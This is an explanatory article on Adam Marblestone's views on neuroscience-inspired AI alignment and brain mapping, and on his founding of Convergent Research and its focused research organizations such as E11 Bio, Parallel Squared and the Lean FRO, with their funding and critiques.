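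This is in tension with Marblestone's hunch about data, because if rich rewards explain why people learn so efficiently, they should matter for capability as well. He accepted part of the point, saying that language models had already shown that a system can learn language without human social drives. The alignment argument is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on evolved rewards being the only route to intelligence.

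Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulties of its own. (Marblestone was eighth of 15 authors, so the review is only a rough guide to his opinions.) Humans fight wars and favour their own groups, so the authors want to copy selected drives and leave out others, such as aggression and the pursuit of power. They like satiety, the tendency to want less of most things after having enough. An AI with that trait would gain little from making a billionth paperclip.

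Finding the brain's cost functions may be harder than choosing among them. Researchers often train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network's internal activity best matches a brain's. But scores on a leading vision benchmark had not improved for six years. In one study of English speakers listening to podcasts, a network that predicted the next word and a network that translated German into English matched the listeners' brain activity equally well. If such different objectives fit equally well, researchers can't tell from the match which one the brain uses.

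### Why he wants more maps

Marblestone's remedy is to study the brain's wiring. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, he and Payne point out that nobody has a wiring diagram of the reward circuits that make mammals mostly cooperative. The 2016 paper had already called for large brain maps to find out where the training signals come from. It cited the fruit fly, in which about twenty types of dopamine neuron each train a separate compartment of the brain's smell-learning centre.

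Patel objected that researchers can read every weight in a language model and still can't really explain why it is intelligent, so a connectome might explain no more about the brain. Marblestone replied that researchers should look for a different kind of explanation. What a trained network does may be too complicated for anyone to describe, but they can still say what architecture, learning rule and cost function produced it. He wants to describe the brain in those terms.

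He expects a connectome to supply a huge number of constraints that rule out wrong theories, although it wouldn't show a learning rule directly. It could show how many kinds of reward signal there are, or whether the frontal cortex connects to the auditory system in the same way as it does to the visual system. Researchers now settle such questions one slow experiment at a time. He proposed mapping a whole mouse brain, the human steering subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts, at a cost of between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars.

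He also described a more direct use of brain data, an idea he credited to the blogger Gwern. A network learning to label pictures of cats and dogs could also learn to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the same pictures. This might push it towards human-like concepts and make it harder to fool. But brain recordings are much harder to collect than labels.

### Progress without copying the brain

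AI has advanced extremely fast without any of this. Anthony Zador, who co-wrote "Rosetta Brains" and the NeuroAI review with Marblestone, told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are "almost a counter-example" to the successes of brain-inspired AI. As far as he could tell, they look very little like anything he expects to find in a brain.

Marblestone didn't dispute the progress of language models. He told Patel that he hadn't really worked on AI since they took off, that their success had surprised him, and that he had no strong claim that they would fall short of human-level intelligence. His doubts came mostly from an intuition, which he presented as one, about how "weirdly different" they are from brains. He was more definite that AI would eventually converge on something like the brain's way of using a model of the world to learn from reward.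 He said that studying today's language models can't replace studying the brain, because researchers can't inspect that future AI before it exists. This reasoning relies on his prediction of convergence, for which he gave little argument.

Marblestone expected AI to become very good at finding proofs, because a computer can check a formal proof and so provide a perfect training signal. That signal is about as simple as a reward can be, so progress in mathematics gives little support to the idea that very capable AI needs rewards as elaborate as evolution's. It is less informative about why people need so little data, since a machine can attempt far more proofs than any mathematician.

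The pace of AI progress affects his plans more than his theory. He conceded that brain maps would hardly matter if AI transformed the world within a couple of years, as in the "AI 2027" scenario, because the maps would come too late to influence AI. His own guess in December 2025 was closer to ten years, and he thought mapping enough brains in that time would take "a really big push".

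## How did he come to found Convergent Research, and what has it achieved?

Marblestone and two doctoral students in Boyden's group at MIT, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne, all had trouble getting large brain-mapping projects started. According to *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation* (MIT, 2025), the three began discussing gaps in science funding more broadly. They came to think that almost nobody supported medium-sized teams of scientists and engineers who wanted to build tools for other researchers. Their answer was the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit start-up with a fixed life, a full-time team and one technical goal.

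Rodriques wrote up the idea in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis. In 2020 Marblestone took a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, where he interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found that they had the same difficulty. He worked on this with Tom Kalil, a former White House technology official.

In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, published on 24 September 2020, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked the next US administration to create 16 FROs over four years for about $1 billion. Each would get $25–75 million over five to seven years. They estimated that this was about ten times a typical academic grant, and compared it with the roughly $55 million the Allen Institute had spent on a mouse brain atlas.

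The first money came from philanthropists instead. Marblestone was an "innovation fellow" at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, when he and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021. MIT also credits Kalil with a part in the launch. Convergent Research's *In the News* describes Convergent as the first initiative of the Schmidt Futures Network, which helped people Schmidt Futures already supported find other funders. In January 2022 Marblestone and his colleagues made the case to a wider scientific audience in a *Nature* article, "Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups".

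### The gap between universities and companies

When Convergent launched, Marblestone used microbes as his example of a gap in research. Biologists do most of their genetic engineering in a few species they know well. Other species might be more useful, but researchers first have to work out how to grow each one and get new DNA into it. In *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, he explained that for university scientists this is a long path to a good paper and the next grant. A company that needs a product within a few years will probably choose a species that is already well understood. Many laboratories would benefit from the missing tools, but no single one has much reason to build them. Cultivarium, one of Convergent's first two FROs, took on this problem.

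Rodriques and Marblestone attributed the gap to incentives. Academic careers reward individual credit, which discourages people from spending years as one member of a large engineering team. Companies are good at teamwork but have little reason to make things that are free for anyone to use. Most US government research money outside defence goes to university laboratories and companies, which face these same incentives. Even DARPA, the US military's research agency and in some ways a model for their proposal, typically has one manager coordinating outside groups.

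Governments sometimes create an organisation for a single technical purpose, as they did with the particle accelerators at CERN. But Marblestone and Gamick call such megaprojects "rare one-offs" in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025). Smaller organisations weren't easy to start either. Rodriques and Marblestone considered five US quantum-technology centres close to FROs, but creating them, at $25 million a year each, took an act of Congress.

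The hope is that one good tool will speed up a whole field, and Marblestone and Gamick cite DNA sequencing as an example. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million bases fell from more than $5,000 to less than a cent, and biologists found many uses for sequencing that its developers hadn't anticipated.

### How an FRO runs

By 2025 Convergent was looking for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million. A team of 20 working for five years on $35 million would cost $350,000 per person per year, including equipment and premises. A chief executive runs each team, much as in a start-up. Rodriques and Marblestone had wanted the core staff to work only for the FRO, with academics as outside advisers. They had also wanted a fixed end date to keep the organisation from drifting from its purpose or stagnating with age.

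Convergent finds projects by roadmapping. It holds workshops, pays for technical reports and asks scientists structured questions about what they can't do and why. Marblestone and Gamick argue that busy scientists have no reason to sketch a $30 million project unless there is a realistic prospect of funding. Convergent then discards any project that an existing institution could do. Its early roadmapping suggested that there are perhaps 100 to 200 gaps of the right size. At $20–50 million each, filling them all would cost $2–10 billion.

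Once an FRO starts, Convergent sits on its board, deals with funders and helps with hiring and technology transfer. Each FRO also recruits a committee of experts to help it find users. The team plans from the outset what will happen to its work. The work may continue as a lasting foundation, a public service or a business, which Marblestone and Gamick call a ".org", a ".gov" and a ".com". Some FROs simply release their data or materials.

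### What three of them have produced

E11 Bio, which Payne runs, continues the barcoded brain mapping that he and Marblestone worked on at MIT. It aims to make maps of the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper, but has not yet done so. It previewed its method, PRISM, in 2024 and had used it to map part of a mouse's hippocampus by June 2025. A preprint followed later that year. The map shows that the chemistry and the tracing work together, but the cost of mapping a whole brain also depends on how fast the microscopes run and how many mistakes people have to correct by hand.

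The Parallel Squared Technology Institute works on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. Genes show what a cell could make, but proteins carry out most of its functions. Measuring proteins is slow because an expensive instrument has to process samples one at a time. Marblestone and Gamick report that Parallel Squared has found ways to run nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. In a late 2025 interview, the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone put the improvement at 27-fold and described it as a gain in cost-performance.

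Higher throughput doesn't necessarily reduce cost by the same factor. Suppose that instrument time makes up 80% of the cost of measuring a sample, and preparation makes up the rest. Running 27 samples together would then cut the cost to 0.2 + 0.8/27, or about 23% of what it was. The saving for a particular laboratory therefore depends on what else it pays for. Rodriques gave proteomics at a hundredth of the cost as an example of what an FRO should aim for, and preparation would also have to become cheaper for a laboratory to save that much.

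Mathematics is an unlikely field for an FRO, since much of it needs only pen and paper. The Lean FRO develops Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. A reader who trusts the checker then only needs to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Marblestone and Gamick had identified Lean early in their roadmapping as a way for mathematicians to trust one another's proofs.

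Lean soon became important for AI as well. A language model can produce an argument that reads well but has a gap only an expert would find. Lean's checker catches such gaps automatically, which provides a signal for training AI, and this is why Marblestone is optimistic about AI and proofs. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system that used Lean became the first AI to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since gone far beyond that. Marblestone and Gamick expect the same methods to help make software more secure, because a programmer can state "this program never does X" as a theorem and prove it.

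The Lean FRO's work has probably spread further than any other FRO's, but the credit is hard to divide. MIT's article gives the impression that the FRO created Lean, but Lean existed first, and volunteers have written much of the mathematics in its library. The FRO supplied paid engineers for software that many people already depended on, which is useful to fund but different from inventing a new tool.

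Convergent's other FROs are Cultivarium, EvE Bio (which looks for unintended targets of approved drugs), Imprint (the immune system), [C]Worthy (carbon removal in the ocean), Arbor Neuroscience (brain interfaces, formerly Forest Neurotech), CHI FRO, Dragonfly, Atlas Ignota, Melody, Oath, Echo Labs and Meridial. Several have released something others can use. In the Federation of American Scientists interview, Marblestone's examples included a very large map of which drugs act on which targets, and a world atlas showing how efficiently adding alkaline material to seawater would remove carbon in different places.

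### What the founders changed their minds about

Marblestone and Gamick worried that good scientists wouldn't join an organisation that offers neither tenure nor shares. This was a smaller problem than they feared, although FROs struggle to match what big technology companies pay for some jobs.

Setting milestones proved harder than expected. The 2020 proposal called for quantitative measures and end-points fixed in advance, and many early FROs copied DARPA, which writes numerical goals into its contracts. But teams couldn't forecast the right goals years ahead, and they learned most from failures. Convergent now asks each FRO for a fixed long-term aim and intermediate goals that can change, and the team revises its near-term plans several times a year. Convergent keeps some go/no-go points, when a team checks whether the project still makes sense and may abandon it.

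Letting teams revise their goals is sensible for research, but it makes them harder to hold to those goals, which loses some of what made FROs attractive to funders. Convergent responds that it sits on the FROs' boards and can insist on the most important milestones, or replace executives if necessary. But it also raises money for the FROs and is the main advocate of the model, so it has its own reasons to want a project to continue.

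Graduate schools rarely teach scientists to run large projects, and some founders found it hard to make big decisions quickly or release work before it felt perfect. So Convergent now recommends executive coaches, and managers with industry experience from early on. Rodriques, who later co-founded another private laboratory, FutureHouse, has seen founders treat secure funding as permission to ignore everyone outside. He strongly disagrees, because teams find out they're going wrong by publishing early and talking to funders. He has also become more relaxed about the format he helped design. He said the five-year term was a guideline, and that a mission can take three years or seven.

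### Governments take an interest

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was the first to pay Convergent to create FROs outside the US. Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* offered promising teams a six-month residency in 2025 to turn an idea into a plan and pitch it for full funding. Nearly 100 teams applied and five took part. Their projects ranged from sharing environmental data to developing hardware that would help govern AI systems.

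Two of them became FROs, both announced on 21 April 2026 (Convergent Research, 2026). Meridial, with £14 million from ARIA, is building microscopes to follow the connections between neurons in living animals over weeks or longer. Methods like E11 Bio's use preserved tissue, so they capture a single moment. Meridial wants to see how the wiring changes with learning, disease or a drug. Echo Labs received £7 million to measure ecosystems and forecast how they will change, roughly as meteorologists do with the weather. According to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), ecologists' data are slow to collect and often incompatible, and existing models don't capture change over time well. A third British FRO, Bind Research, started outside Convergent with support from another government programme. It studies "disordered" proteins, which are hard to design drugs for because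 they lack a stable shape.

In the US, the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with FROs. Later that year the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a pilot programme worth up to $1 billion for independent research organisations. Rodriques and Marblestone had asked for the same sum five years earlier, although the NSF's money isn't only for FROs. *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding* describes an NSF call for "X-Labs". Applicants must be substantially independent of universities and companies, so a full-time university researcher would find it hard to qualify. One test is whether applicants can decide on staff and research direction in days rather than weeks.

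### Are they worth the money?

Wagen (2023) makes fun of the idea in *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations*, a post he labels as sarcasm. A small, for-profit organisation with one technical goal is a start-up, so the post raises the fair question of why anyone needs a nonprofit version. Marblestone answers that investors need a return, so a start-up has to restrict access to its tool or move on to something it can sell. Lean is an example that supports his argument. Marblestone said that AI companies worth over a billion dollars had emerged partly because of such software, and they could build on it because it was free. The argument is weaker for a tool with a few rich customers, such as a faster way to test drugs, which a company might well develop on its own.

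If Rodriques and Marblestone's comparison is right, a funder who pays for one FRO gives up about ten ordinary grants. The case for doing so is that the FRO can save money elsewhere. A $35 million FRO that halves the price of some measurement pays for itself once laboratories have made measurements that would have cost $70 million at the old price. In a big field that could happen quickly, but only if people adopt the tool. Marblestone and Gamick now stress that a working prototype isn't enough, and tell FROs to look for users and partners early. Forest Neurotech, for example, saved months by using another company's ultrasound chip.

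An FRO's future after its funding ends is less clear. Reinhardt (2022), in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, supports independent research organisations but warns that those relying on philanthropy are "perennially underfunded". An FRO's fixed life limits how much money it needs, but somebody still has to pay to maintain the software or host the data afterwards. Marblestone and Gamick acknowledge that raising more money partway through is especially hard for a fast-moving team, so they try to secure most of the budget at the start. They would also like to fund some projects just far enough to test the hardest part before committing to the rest. By late 2025 a few FROs had become new nonprofits, and Marblestone expected the first major commercial spin-outs soon. It's too early to know how many of these successors will last.

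Nearly all the published evidence of success comes from Convergent, its FROs and their supporters. Marblestone told MIT that "no other entity could have released these tools". He can't show this, since nobody knows what universities or companies would have done with the same money, and Lean had got started without an FRO. But he also thought people should judge FROs over about ten years, by whether they lead to companies, partnerships and larger projects as well as by their tools. For the first two FROs, that means waiting until about 2031. Rodriques called the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

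### Convergent's growth and his departure

Convergent grew quickly. In March 2023, Schmidt Futures and the investor Ken Griffin committed $50 million to it for two new FROs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By April 2026, Convergent's *About us* page said it had secured almost $400 million from more than 30 funders for almost a dozen FROs, though the article on the NSF's X-Labs says it had spent that much. By December 2026, the totals were more than $450 million and 15 FROs, or about $30 million each. Rodriques and Marblestone had asked the government for 16 FROs at an average of more than $60 million each.

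Marblestone told MIT in 2025 that supporting FROs was the highest-impact work of his career. In 2026, after five years, he stepped down as Convergent's chief executive and became an adviser. Convergent's profile still listed him as CEO that spring, and many other biographies still do. Gamick, originally the chief operating officer, was already president by April, before Marblestone stepped down.
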